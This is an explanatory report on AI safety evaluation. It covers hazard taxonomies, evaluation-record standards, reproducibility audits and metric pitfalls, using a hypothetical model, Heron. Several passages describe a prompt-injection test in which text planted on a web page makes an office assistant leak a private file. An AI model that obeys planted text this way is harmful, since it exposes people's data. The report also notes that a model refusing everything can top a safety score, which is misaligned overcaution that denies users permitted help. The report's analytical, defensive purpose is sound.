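| Forum, evaluations | Biological safety tests | 3 methods, 4 domains | December 2024 |
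| Forum, safeguards | Protections against biological misuse | 5 functions, 3 levels | July 2025 |

### One harmful request in two taxonomies

Suppose a user asks Heron to write a program that steals passwords. AILuminate counts hacking as a nonviolent crime, along with fraud, arson and drug offences. The MIT domain taxonomy puts the request in the subdomain "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which also covers nerve agents. The causal taxonomy classifies the risk as caused by a human, intentionally, after deployment.

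A second user asks for an email that impersonates a bank. AILuminate puts this request in the same class as the password stealer, but the MIT taxonomy has a separate subdomain for fraud and scams. The two taxonomies' categories therefore only partly overlap, so neither taxonomy is just a finer division of the other.

Comparing the published definitions gives these matches:

| AILuminate hazard | MIT subdomain | Match |
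|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | MIT's class is broader |
| Hate | Exposure to toxic content | MIT's class is broader |
| Nonviolent crimes | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Partial: both include hacking |
| Nonviolent crimes | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Partial: both include fraud |
| Specialized advice | False or misleading information | Related: AILuminate ignores whether advice is true |

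The "broader" matches become "narrower" ones when read from right to left. None of the five matches is exact. An exact match would be more likely if two laboratories had copied AILuminate's definition of hate and one called it "hate" while the other called it "hate speech".

### How a crosswalk stores a match

Nexus stores its mappings between taxonomies in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. Each row lists a class in one taxonomy, a class in another and the relation between them, and can record who made the match, when and on what basis. A sample row in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* links AILuminate's "Violent Crimes" to the Atlas's "Harmful output" as a related match made by hand. A risk in Nexus has separate fields for exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches. The record for "evasion attack", which means slightly altering an input to make a model go wrong,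 lists information security in a US government framework as a broader match.

The type of match determines what software can safely do with a score. If two classes match exactly and their tests are comparable, it can combine their results. With a broader match, it can count Heron's failures on nerve agents towards MIT's class for cyberattacks and weapons. It can't count failures in MIT's class towards Heron's, because they might involve hacking.

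Partial matches cause more trouble. Nexus has no field specifically for them, so a curator would have to choose "close" or "related", and neither shows which parts of the two classes overlap. To convert a score for nonviolent crimes into the MIT classes, an analyst would need to re-sort the individual requests. Every Eval Ever can store those requests in its companion file, but the file is optional.

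Software can propose matches by comparing the meanings of the descriptions or by asking a language model whether two risks are related. IBM calls this feature experimental and says human verification is essential.

### How the choice of classes changes a score

Suppose a laboratory sends Heron and a rival model the same 200 requests. Each model gives 14 unsafe responses.

| Topic | Requests | Unsafe responses from Heron | Unsafe responses from the rival |
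|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 4 (5%) | 12 (15%) |
| Hacking | 20 | 8 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Weapons | 100 | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) |

If the laboratory merges fraud and hacking into a single class of nonviolent crimes, as AILuminate does, both models score 12%. That score hides Heron's serious weakness on hacking, which would matter a great deal to a company building a coding assistant.

Now suppose the laboratory calculates an overall score by averaging the rates of the classes.

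| Classes | Heron | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud / hacking / weapons | 15.7% | 5.7% |
| Fraud and hacking / weapons | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Fraud / hacking and weapons | 6.7% | 8.3% |

On the same responses, the rival is much safer under the first set of classes, the models tie under the second, and Heron is safer under the third. Counting all 200 responses equally would give both models 7% under any grouping, but that figure depends on how many requests the laboratory chose to write on each topic.

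AILuminate uses the same number of prompts for each of its twelve hazards, and its overall grade counts all responses equally, so each hazard makes up a twelfth of the test. Defamation has the same weight as child sexual exploitation, while hacking, fraud, arson and several other crimes share one twelfth as nonviolent crimes. If a committee split nonviolent crimes into two classes and kept 1,000 prompts for each, their weight would rise from 8% of the test to 15%, even if the committee did not consider them more serious than before.

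The number of classes can also depend on practical needs. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven classes so that a small safety filter has enough training examples of each. The paper describes the conversion back to the original hazards as "lossy but consistent". A label for a merged class always maps to the same group of hazards, but it doesn't identify which one the filter detected.

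### AIRO's links between cause, harm and control

A label such as "privacy" doesn't show how the harm comes about or what might prevent it. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), from Golpayegani and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin, breaks a risk into parts and links them. It has 56 classes and 61 relations between things. A relation called `hasRisk` connects an AI system, or one of its components, to a risk. The test in which a web page tricks Heron's office assistant into leaking a file could be described like this:

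| Part | Role in AIRO | In the leak test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Can give rise to a risk; hazards and threats are both types of it | An instruction planted on a web page |
| Vulnerability | Leaves a system open to a risk source | The assistant obeys text on pages it reads |
| Risk | An uncertain state with the potential to cause harm | Private files may leak |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of the risk | A stranger receives a file |
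| Impact | The effect of that outcome on people, society or the environment | An employee's medical details become public |
| Risk control | Detects, reduces or removes any of the above, except the vulnerability | A filter on outgoing email |

With records in this form, software could find every system that has this risk and no control for it. It could also distinguish a test of how often the assistant leaks files from a test of how often the filter stops a leak, though a taxonomy might file both under "privacy". The classes for threats and vulnerabilities can hold at least part of the threat model, which had no field of its own in ML-Schema or Every Eval Ever.

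AIRO separates consequences from impacts because international risk management standards focus on effects on an organisation's objectives, while the EU's AI Act addresses people's health, safety and rights. If Heron leaks a file, the company loses a secret and the employee loses some privacy. An assessment of only the company's loss would miss the employee's.

The ontology contains only general concepts. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, supplies 402 specific classes, including 118 purposes for which people use AI, 44 risk sources and 20 controls. Golpayegani and colleagues applied both to three cases: a hypothetical tool for supervising online exams, Uber's facial recognition check for drivers, and a Spanish police system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. They present these cases as a demonstration of what the ontologies can describe and don't claim that the vocabulary is complete.

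Nexus takes its concept of risk largely from AIRO, and a W3C community group has added both AIRO and VAIR to its Data Privacy Vocabulary. Like ML-Schema, that vocabulary is not a W3C standard, according to the notice on the group's *Risk Extension*. AIRO's core classes describe systems and their risks, so a laboratory would still need a run record for the score, settings and harness.

### Whether people apply the classes in the same way

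Results sorted by hazard are comparable only if different people sort them the same way. To train AILuminate's automatic evaluator, MLCommons hired two companies to label chatbot responses. Three raters judged whether each response in the sample violated the rules, and the majority decided the label, so a two-to-one vote produced the same label as a unanimous one.

The raters didn't have to say which hazard category a response violated, so these votes don't measure agreement on the categories. Ghosh and colleagues want clearer instructions and more ratings per response, which suggests that even the simpler judgement was sometimes difficult.

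The evaluator trained on these labels is a group of language models. MLCommons designed it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it flags many safe responses as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues believe its errors are the largest source of uncertainty in the benchmark, and the margin of error for a chatbot's result can span more than one grade.

A single reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository and discussed it with the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. They report that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 articles (91%), but those reviewers were judging whether an article was relevant to the project, which is easier than choosing among 24 subdomains.

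A percentage like this can also be misleading, because two people who label most items the same way will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge 100 of Heron's responses:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
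| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 responses, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.92. Each rater calls 6% of the responses unsafe. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said "unsafe" with probability 0.06 × 0.06 and "safe" with probability 0.94 × 0.94. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the sum of these, or about 0.887. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

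A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here, despite the 92% agreement, because the raters agreed on only two of the ten responses that at least one of them called unsafe. Safety tests of modern chatbots often produce data like this, because most responses are safe.

Little can be concluded from 21 agreements out of 23 without the same correction. If each reviewer had accepted only one article, and each a different one, kappa would be slightly below zero. If both had accepted the same 11 articles and each had also accepted one that the other rejected, kappa would be 0.83.

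Even a high kappa would show only that raters agreed with each other, since three ordinary raters could all mistake an unacceptable answer for a safe one. For responses about suicide and self-harm, MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to look for unacceptable answers that an average rater might miss.

### Hazards that don't fit the list

AILuminate tests one prompt and one response at a time, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives bias as an example of a hazard the benchmark omits because testing for it requires a longer context or repeated interactions. The benchmark's rules also reflect American norms. These limits make the benchmark easier to run the same way on many chatbots, but they exclude responses that are harmful only because of who receives them or what came before.

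Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out hazards they considered "untestable", such as environmental damage. Discrimination is part of the first domain in the MIT taxonomy, yet a chatbot could get AILuminate's top grade without being tested for bias. MLCommons has supported work on a possible test for one fairly measurable part of bias. The test gives a model pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and compares the tone of its responses.

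Classes can also overlap. A response that endorses violence against a racial group belongs under both hate and violent crimes, but it counts only once toward AILuminate's grades. Slattery and colleagues accept that AI-generated disinformation fits both misinformation and misuse, and their coders put such risks in the most relevant class. The number of risks in a class therefore depends partly on which class the coders chose for risks that fit more than one.

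Heron's leaked files show both problems. In the MIT taxonomy, they could come under either loss of privacy or attacks on AI systems. AILuminate's privacy category covers only personal information, so a leaked business plan might not count. Researchers have begun to build separate taxonomies for tests of agents, partly because such cases fit poorly into lists written for chatbots.

The best argument for these lists is that people can use them to see what is missing. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they reviewed covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, ranging from one to 20. Only 7% of the frameworks mentioned risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems. Calculating these figures required a common list. The Frontier Model Forum plans to map specific threats onto its taxonomy of biological tests to find threats that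 no test covers.

This defence works well for hazards that at least one list includes, but less well for new ones. The MIT repository draws on published frameworks, so a hazard missing from all 74 is likely to be missing there too. The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so readers can't tell from it whether omitting a rarely mentioned risk is dangerous or reasonable. And only people who look at a list can see its gaps. Ghosh and colleagues describe AILuminate's omissions in their paper, but a buyer who sees only the grade "Very Good" won't learn that the test left out bias.

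## Whether shared records make evaluations reproducible

An evaluation is reproducible if someone else can rerun it and get the same result within expected variation. That requires knowing how the first tester ran it. In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition published an audit of how often public results include this information, along with Evaluation Cards, the website that produced the audit's figures. The site combines run records from Every Eval Ever with automatically drafted benchmark cards and public information about models.

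The coalition interviewed about a dozen people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. Nearly all the technical people worried about whether they could rerun a result, and all the policy people wanted to know who had reported it. The site therefore has two views of the same data. The research view lists the missing settings by name, and the summary view has a plain sentence saying that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

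### Matching names across sources

The software first splits each record into single scores. One HELM record, for example, holds GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks and the mean of those scores. The software marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of site-wide averages. This addresses the complaint from reviewers of Every Eval Ever that averages look like individual results.

It then looks up each model, benchmark and metric in a list of known aliases. It tries an exact match first, then one that ignores capitalization and punctuation (so "MMLU-Pro" matches "mmlu pro"), and then one that strips a few common suffixes. Names that still have no match keep their original form and go to a person for review.

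The coalition checked 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand. The software was right on 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent, all three names would be right in about two-thirds of results. The actual share is probably higher, since the check gave obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones. But the coalition had refined its matching rules on the same collection, so the software may be less accurate on new data.

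A wrong match can make two results appear to disagree when they don't. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the site lists scores of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact for "Llama 3.2". Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The opposite error, treating one benchmark as two, would hide real disagreements.

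Each score then gets a path with five levels. This is the path for one of the GPT-4o scores:

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Family | HELM |
| Composite | HELM Capabilities, a suite of five benchmarks |
| Benchmark | MMLU-Pro |
| Split | None here; a multilingual benchmark might have one for each language |
| Metric | "COT correct", the share of right answers when the model reasons before answering |

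The benchmark level lets a reader find other organisations' MMLU-Pro scores for GPT-4o, whichever suite they came from. The metric level keeps "COT correct" separate from ordinary accuracy.

### Four signals

The site calculates four signals from the joined data. The first is reproducibility. In the June version, a result needed two settings: the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model could produce. Tests of agents also needed the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. For a result *r*,

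*G*(*r*) = 1 − ∏ pop(*f*, *r*)

where pop(*f*, *r*) is 1 if the record fills in the required field *f* and 0 if it doesn't. One empty field makes the product zero, so *G* becomes 1 and the site reports a gap. Rowan Lab's record of the leak test gives the temperature and the harness but not the other three, so it has a gap.

Completeness is the average score of the benchmark's documentation over 28 fields, which cover topics such as the benchmark's goals, scoring and known limitations. A field with several parts can earn a fraction of a point.

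Provenance shows whether a score came from the model's developer, an outsider or both together, and whether anyone else has reported one. It also lists the risks on the benchmark's card.

The fourth signal, comparability, applies when there are at least two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. The site flags them if

(highest score − lowest score) / (length of the metric's scale) > 0.05

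It runs this check twice, once across set-ups used by the same party and once across parties. Heron's leak rates of 0.12 and 0.31 would be flagged because they are 19 points apart on a 100-point scale.

The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. If two laboratories each wrote 100 scenarios and Heron's true leak rate were 30% on both kinds, their scores would still differ by more than five points about 40% of the time. On a benchmark with 50,000 questions, a gap of four points would almost certainly be real, but the site wouldn't flag it.

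### What the June audit found

The audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 reported results. Its main percentages have different denominators.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one required setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Documentation fields filled in, for the median benchmark | 10.7% | 28 fields, across 635 benchmarks |
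| Only one party has reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Parties disagree by more than 5% of the scale | 7.2% | Pairs with more than one reporting party, about 900 |
| Organisations disagree by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric |

The last two figures measure disagreement over different sets, and neither is the overall rate. The 7.2% is a share of all pairs of model and benchmark that more than one party has reported on, including pairs that can't show a disagreement because the parties used different metrics. The 51.9% covers only groups in which several organisations reported a score on the same metric, and 94 of those 181 groups disagreed. The groups come from at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 of the roughly 900 pairs had no scores to compare. The 51.9% is therefore closer to what a reader wants to know, but it comes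 from a small and unrepresentative set. People may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt its score.

The median completeness score of 10.7% mostly reflects how many cards the coalition had drafted. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card scored 93% and the others 11%. The median equals 3 of 28 fields, roughly what a run record can supply by itself. Even a benchmark described thoroughly in a paper would score this low until the coalition made a card for it.

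Two of the 28 fields, a link to a plan registered before the test and the benchmark's current status, were empty for every benchmark. So even the best-documented benchmarks can have at most 26 of the 28 fields filled in, or 93%.

Results on safety benchmarks were more likely to come from outsiders. The model's developer was the only source for 15.1% of entries on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The categories are rough because a language model assigned them from the benchmarks' names before people checked its work. For example, it first put JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, under law. The count also leaves out safety tests that companies ran but never published.

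### What an empty field means

EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats every absent field as "a claim not made". The coalition's guide for policymakers calls an undisclosed detail a claim "intentionally" not made. That reading would be fair if developers had filled in the records themselves. But most records come from software that collected scores from papers and leaderboards, so an empty field may only mean that the software didn't collect the setting.

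Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, for example, publishes the two settings that the June audit required: temperature and maximum output tokens. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a temperature of 0 for ordinary models and usually 0.6 for reasoning models. The company normally caps ordinary models at 16,384 output tokens and gives reasoning models the most their makers allow. The converter that brings the company's results into Every Eval Ever collects scores, prices and response times, but its description mentions neither setting.

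Similarly, Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard was meant to test models in exactly the same set-up, according to its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. When a user called ekurtic asked for the full pipeline in *Locally reproducible Leaderboard (v2) scores*, a maintainer replied that it was already public and that the documentation explained how to reproduce a score.

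Published instructions can still be wrong. In *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*, another user, pankajmathur, tried to rerun the leaderboard's tests. The maintainers who helped noticed that the user's command lacked an option to present the solved examples as turns in a conversation, and admitted that their documentation was probably out of date. A run record with the exact command would have prevented this omission.

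These two sources and the paper website alphaXiv account for 87% of the runs in Every Eval Ever. The 96.5% figure is therefore good evidence that readers can't get the settings from the shared record, but much weaker evidence that evaluators didn't publish them. To check whether they did, someone would have to take a random sample of results with empty fields and search the original papers, appendices and code for the missing settings.

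The same problem affects the audit's comparison of developers with outsiders. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, developers' records had none of the required settings, and outsiders' records had 16.6% of them. Developers may well disclose less, but the gap could also come from how the records were made. An outsider who converts a harness log gets the temperature into the record automatically, while a score copied from a company's announcement usually comes without any settings.

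Batzner and colleagues measured how often the fields in Every Eval Ever are filled in. They calculated the rate for each of the 31 reporting formats in the database and then averaged the rates.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the data source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
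| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |
| Model's licence | 3% |
| Model's number of parameters | 3% |

These averages give a small leaderboard as much weight as alphaXiv, which has more than 160,000 runs. The inference platform is unknown or absent in over 98% of all runs, compared with 73% in the table's average. Both figures are correct, and they differ because some formats include the settings but the formats that supply most of the data don't. Evaluation Cards draws on the same database, so its audit doesn't independently confirm either figure.

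### When the required fields are not enough

A filled-in record can also fail to make a test repeatable. The two conflicting runs of LLaMA 65B on MMLU could both have passed the June check, which did not cover the prompt or the scoring. In the harnesses that compared the probabilities of the options, temperature would not have mattered, because they did not sample answers.

The coalition has since replaced the two basic settings with a longer list. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* now names eight items, some of which apply only to certain tests:

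- decoding (temperature or a similar setting)
- the budget for reasoning
- output length
- the harness
- the harness's version
- how an agent's context is shortened or managed
- the test set
- the number of attempts

This is a clear improvement, particularly for the LLaMA case, where the harness was the most useful clue. The new check also drops the decoding and output-length requirements for tests scored from probabilities.

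It is still lenient in places. One field satisfies an item, so a record can pass on "test set" by giving only the number of questions. If a record doesn't indicate whether the test involved an agent, the site skips the items specific to agents. Rowan Lab could therefore do better by not mentioning Heron's scaffold than by mentioning it and forgetting the number of attempts. The prompt is also not on the list, although the EvalEval Coalition asks developers elsewhere to disclose their prompts, random seeds and code.

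EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that, under the new definition, 78% of 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark, split and metric have a gap. The earlier figure was 96.5%, but the definition changed and the collection grew between the two counts, so the fall is not evidence that evaluators disclose more. Separating the causes would require applying one definition to both versions of the data.

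### Rerunning HELM

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Batzner and colleagues. They reran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks in which the model answers a single prompt. They then converted HELM's official results and their own into Every Eval Ever's format and compared them question by question for each of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

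They matched the questions using a hash, a short code computed from the prompt and the first correct answer. Changing either one produces a different code. They then counted how often the official and new scores for the same question were equal.

The questions matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. Some of the 39 agreed completely, and the others fell short for several reasons.

| Where the results differed | What the records showed | Cause | How the team traced it |
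|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching, all three models | The two runs had no questions in common | A software library put rows in a different order | Reran HELM with old and new versions of the library |
| Synthetic reasoning, Pythia | The official answers were blank | The official run cut off each answer at its first line break | HELM's own lower-level files |
| WikiFact, all three models | Random sampling was on; about 92% of scores agreed | Probably chance | Settings in the records and a simple probability model |
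| Several others, mostly Pythia | Same questions, different answers | Unknown | Not traced |

In the Entity-Matching task, a model must decide whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM builds a table of possible pairs and draws 1,000 of them at random, with a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. A newer version of pandas, a library for handling tables, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different pairs. Because HELM numbers the pairs in order after drawing them, all 1,000 identifiers still matched between the official run and the new one. A researcher who relied on those identifiers would have compared answers to different questions. The hash revealed the mismatch immediately, but not its cause.

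The Pythia case shows that the two settings in the June check do little to guarantee that a result can be reproduced. HELM's instructions for the synthetic reasoning test set the temperature to 0, limited answers to 20 tokens, and told the software to stop at a line break. In the official run, every answer began with a line break, so HELM deleted all the text and scored the model zero. The new run produced text, including some correct answers. The official run had probably gone through a commercial service, Together.ai, while the new one used software on the team's own machines. The Every Eval Ever record showed the blank answers, but the team had to consult HELM's files and source code to learn about the service.

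WikiFact tests knowledge of facts, and its instructions call for a temperature of 1 and five answers per question, so some variation is normal. If a model has probability *p* of scoring on a question, two independent runs agree on it with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

because they must both succeed or both fail. With *p* at 0.04 for every question, this comes to 92%, close to the observed 92.2%, 92.0% and 92.7%. Real questions vary in difficulty, which raises the expected agreement, since both runs tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The figures are therefore compatible with chance but don't prove it. As with the raters of Heron's responses, high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every score is zero.

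The team suspected that the software that ran the models caused the remaining differences. But they couldn't tell from the records whether the cause was instead a different copy of the model or a change in numerical precision.

Records were more conclusive in a separate comparison of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Two programs gave Llama-2-7B perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79 on the same text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*/*N*, where *L* is the model's total error and *N* is the length of the text. Both programs had the same *L*, but one measured *N* in tokens and the other in words. The two metrics had different names in the records, so a reader could see the cause without rerunning anything.

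The experiment supports keeping results for each question, because average scores alone would not have revealed that the Entity-Matching runs had no questions in common. However, Every Eval Ever makes this detailed file optional, and HELM publishes its prompts and answers more freely than most. The three models are also free to download and don't change. A record of settings won't let an outsider repeat a test of a commercial chatbot if the company has altered or withdrawn the model.

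The team also didn't test whether people given full records reproduced more results than people given only scores. It showed that records help experts diagnose a failed reproduction, which is useful, but it didn't show that records make success more likely.

### Does adopting a standard help?

No published study appears to have compared evaluations from before and after evaluators adopted Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards or STREAM (the standard for reports on chemical and biological risks), all of which are recent. STREAM grades exist for three company reports that predate the standard, and these could serve as a baseline for such a study.

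The nearest evidence in AI concerns research papers. In 2019, the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share their code. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. This rise can't be attributed to the checklist alone, because the code policy arrived at the same time and sharing code was already becoming more common. The figure also doesn't show whether the code reproduced the results.

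Medicine has tested a reporting standard far more thoroughly. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments to participants by chance. One item, for example, covers how the researchers generated the random sequence. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues reviewed CONSORT's effects in 2012 for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Most of these evaluations compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't, or the same journals before and after endorsement.

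Trials in endorsing journals had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant. The evidence was weak because many of the evaluations had a high or unclear risk of bias, and journals that endorse a checklist may already attract more careful authors. Endorsement often meant little more than a line in the instructions to authors, and many reports in endorsing journals still left out important details.

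A widely endorsed checklist probably improved how trials were reported, even with little enforcement, and there was no sign that it made reporting worse. This is modestly encouraging for AI. AI evaluation also has an advantage over trials, because a harness can record the temperature, version and prompt automatically, while researchers reporting a trial have to remember to describe their methods.

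However, a medical journal can refuse to publish an incomplete report. AI companies publish their own reports, so a database that collects scores afterwards can't stop them from publishing incomplete ones. CONSORT's results are more relevant to a conference or regulator that requires complete records than to a website that lists what is missing.

The Cochrane review also measured whether reports were complete, not whether other researchers got the same result when they repeated a trial. Repeating a trial requires new patients and can take years, but many AI evaluations take hours, so researchers could measure their reproducibility directly. They could give some randomly chosen teams a full run record and the others the ordinary published description of the same test, then count how many teams in each group reproduce the score within the expected variation.

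## Whether shared labels make safety results comparable

Sometimes a complete record is all a reader needs to compare two results. The two perplexities that Batzner and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, 5.4687 per token and 8.7939 per word, are the clearest case. Both come from the same total error, *L*, so a reader who knows the number of tokens per word can turn either figure into the other:

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens ÷ words)

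The published figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, and 5.4687 to the power 1.28 is about 8.8.

The denominator also changes how far apart two models appear. OPT-6.7B, an older model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token, twice Llama's, and 12.29 per word, only 40% higher than Llama's. Llama's tokenizer splits the text into more pieces than OPT's does, and smaller pieces are easier to predict, so measuring per token makes Llama look better.

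A field for the denominator solves this problem because everyone agrees on what *L* is, but for most safety metrics there is no agreement on what quantity the name refers to.

### Metrics that share only a name

Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. One sheet of the catalogue describes the benchmarks. A separate sheet has a row for each metric, with its formula, its method and the ways it departs from the standard definition. Solanke found several families of metrics whose members have the same or nearly the same name but count different things:

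| Name | In one benchmark | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Short factual answers that are right (SimpleQA) | Explicit rules that the model obeys (RuLES) |
| Safety score | Secrets the model keeps (NESSiE) | A weighted score for medical safety (MedSafetyBench) |
| Refusal rate | Refusals of harmful requests (SafetyPrompts) | Refusals of safe requests (OR-Bench) |
| Attack success rate | Every successful attack | Successful attacks, counting each strategy once |

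The refusal row is a real version of Heron's two scores of 85%, one of which was good and the other bad.

The catalogue shows that such collisions happen in well-known benchmarks, but Solanke concedes that it has no full count of them. It uses controlled vocabularies for features such as task type but describes metrics in free text, so software still can't distinguish between two different metrics that are both called "safety score".

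### A model that refuses everything

*NESSiE* (Bertram and Geiping, 2026), one of the benchmarks in that table, has three scores, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking. In each of its 41 simple test cases, a model must give a piece of information to one user and withhold it from another under the same standing instructions. Software checks each answer for a keyword. The Safe score is the share of cases in which the model withholds the keyword when it should, and the Helpful score is the share in which it provides the keyword when it should. The joint score, Safe & Helpful, is the share in which it does both.

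The first two rows below are imaginary models, and the others are real results.

| Model | Safe | Helpful | Safe & Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Reveals everything | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 0.627 | 0.997 | 0.624 |

The model that refuses everything ranks first on the Safe score alone, although it is unusable. GPT-OSS 20B also scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Safe score but lower on the joint score.

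The joint score contains information that the other two lack. If all three are shares of the same test cases, then

joint = safe + helpful − 1 + share of cases in which the model fails both ways

Qwen3 VL 32B's joint score of 0.624 is exactly 0.627 + 0.997 − 1, so the model almost never failed both ways on one case. Mistral 7B failed both ways in about 7% of cases. A model with 0.8 on both separate scores could have a joint score anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Nobody could calculate the joint score from a database that stored only the two averages, which is another reason to keep results for each test item.

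A metric can also reward a model for crying wolf. R-Judge asks a model to read logs of agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe logs that the model catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of logs that really are unsafe, π. Its score is therefore

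F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe logs (π) is 0.527, so a program that labels every log unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe logs from unsafe ones to some extent. On a dataset with 80% unsafe logs, the same program would score 0.89. Readers could work out this baseline from a record that gave π, but a record with only "F1: 0.69" would look like a moderately good result.

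### Attack success rates

Attack success rate is usually a simple fraction, which makes it seem easier to compare across evaluations. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare and each estimate is accurate.

Rates often fail the first condition because testers allow different numbers of attempts. An attack that works with probability *p* on each try succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability

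1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first used 392 answers per request and the second only one. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The number of attempts is ordinary metadata, and a record that included it would have shown the mismatch.

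Errors by the judge are harder to spot. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. If the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, the expected score is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give in to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. One system still scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Error rates that would produce these scores are:

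| System | Real successes recognised | Failures wrongly counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 0.46 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |

Both run records would name the same judge, version and prompt, and a reader would wrongly conclude that system A was safer. This is a realistic worry. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models.

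Someone who checks a sample of each system's answers by hand can calculate the true rate as (score − *f*) / (*t* − *f*), which gives 0.5 for both. A record could easily store *t* and *f*, but somebody has to measure them first, separately for each model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic judges with human labels and concludes that results also vary with the choice of judge.

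### Forty benchmarks for agents

All these problems concern one metric at a time. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined whether whole benchmarks give consistent results about which models are safe. They sorted 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave along six axes. Unlike hazard taxonomies, which classify the danger a test is about, these axes describe how the test works.

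| Axis | Question | Most common answer among the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | What pushes the agent towards harm? | Its environment, such as a web page (13) |
| Realism | Where does the agent act? | In a sandbox, an isolated test environment (34) |
| Capabilities | What can the agent use? | A fixed set of tools (26) |
| Scoring | What decides whether it was safe? | Fixed rules (28) |
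| Level of behaviour | What counts as a failure? | A single prohibited action (16) |
| Usefulness | Does the test also check that the agent does its job? | No (24) |

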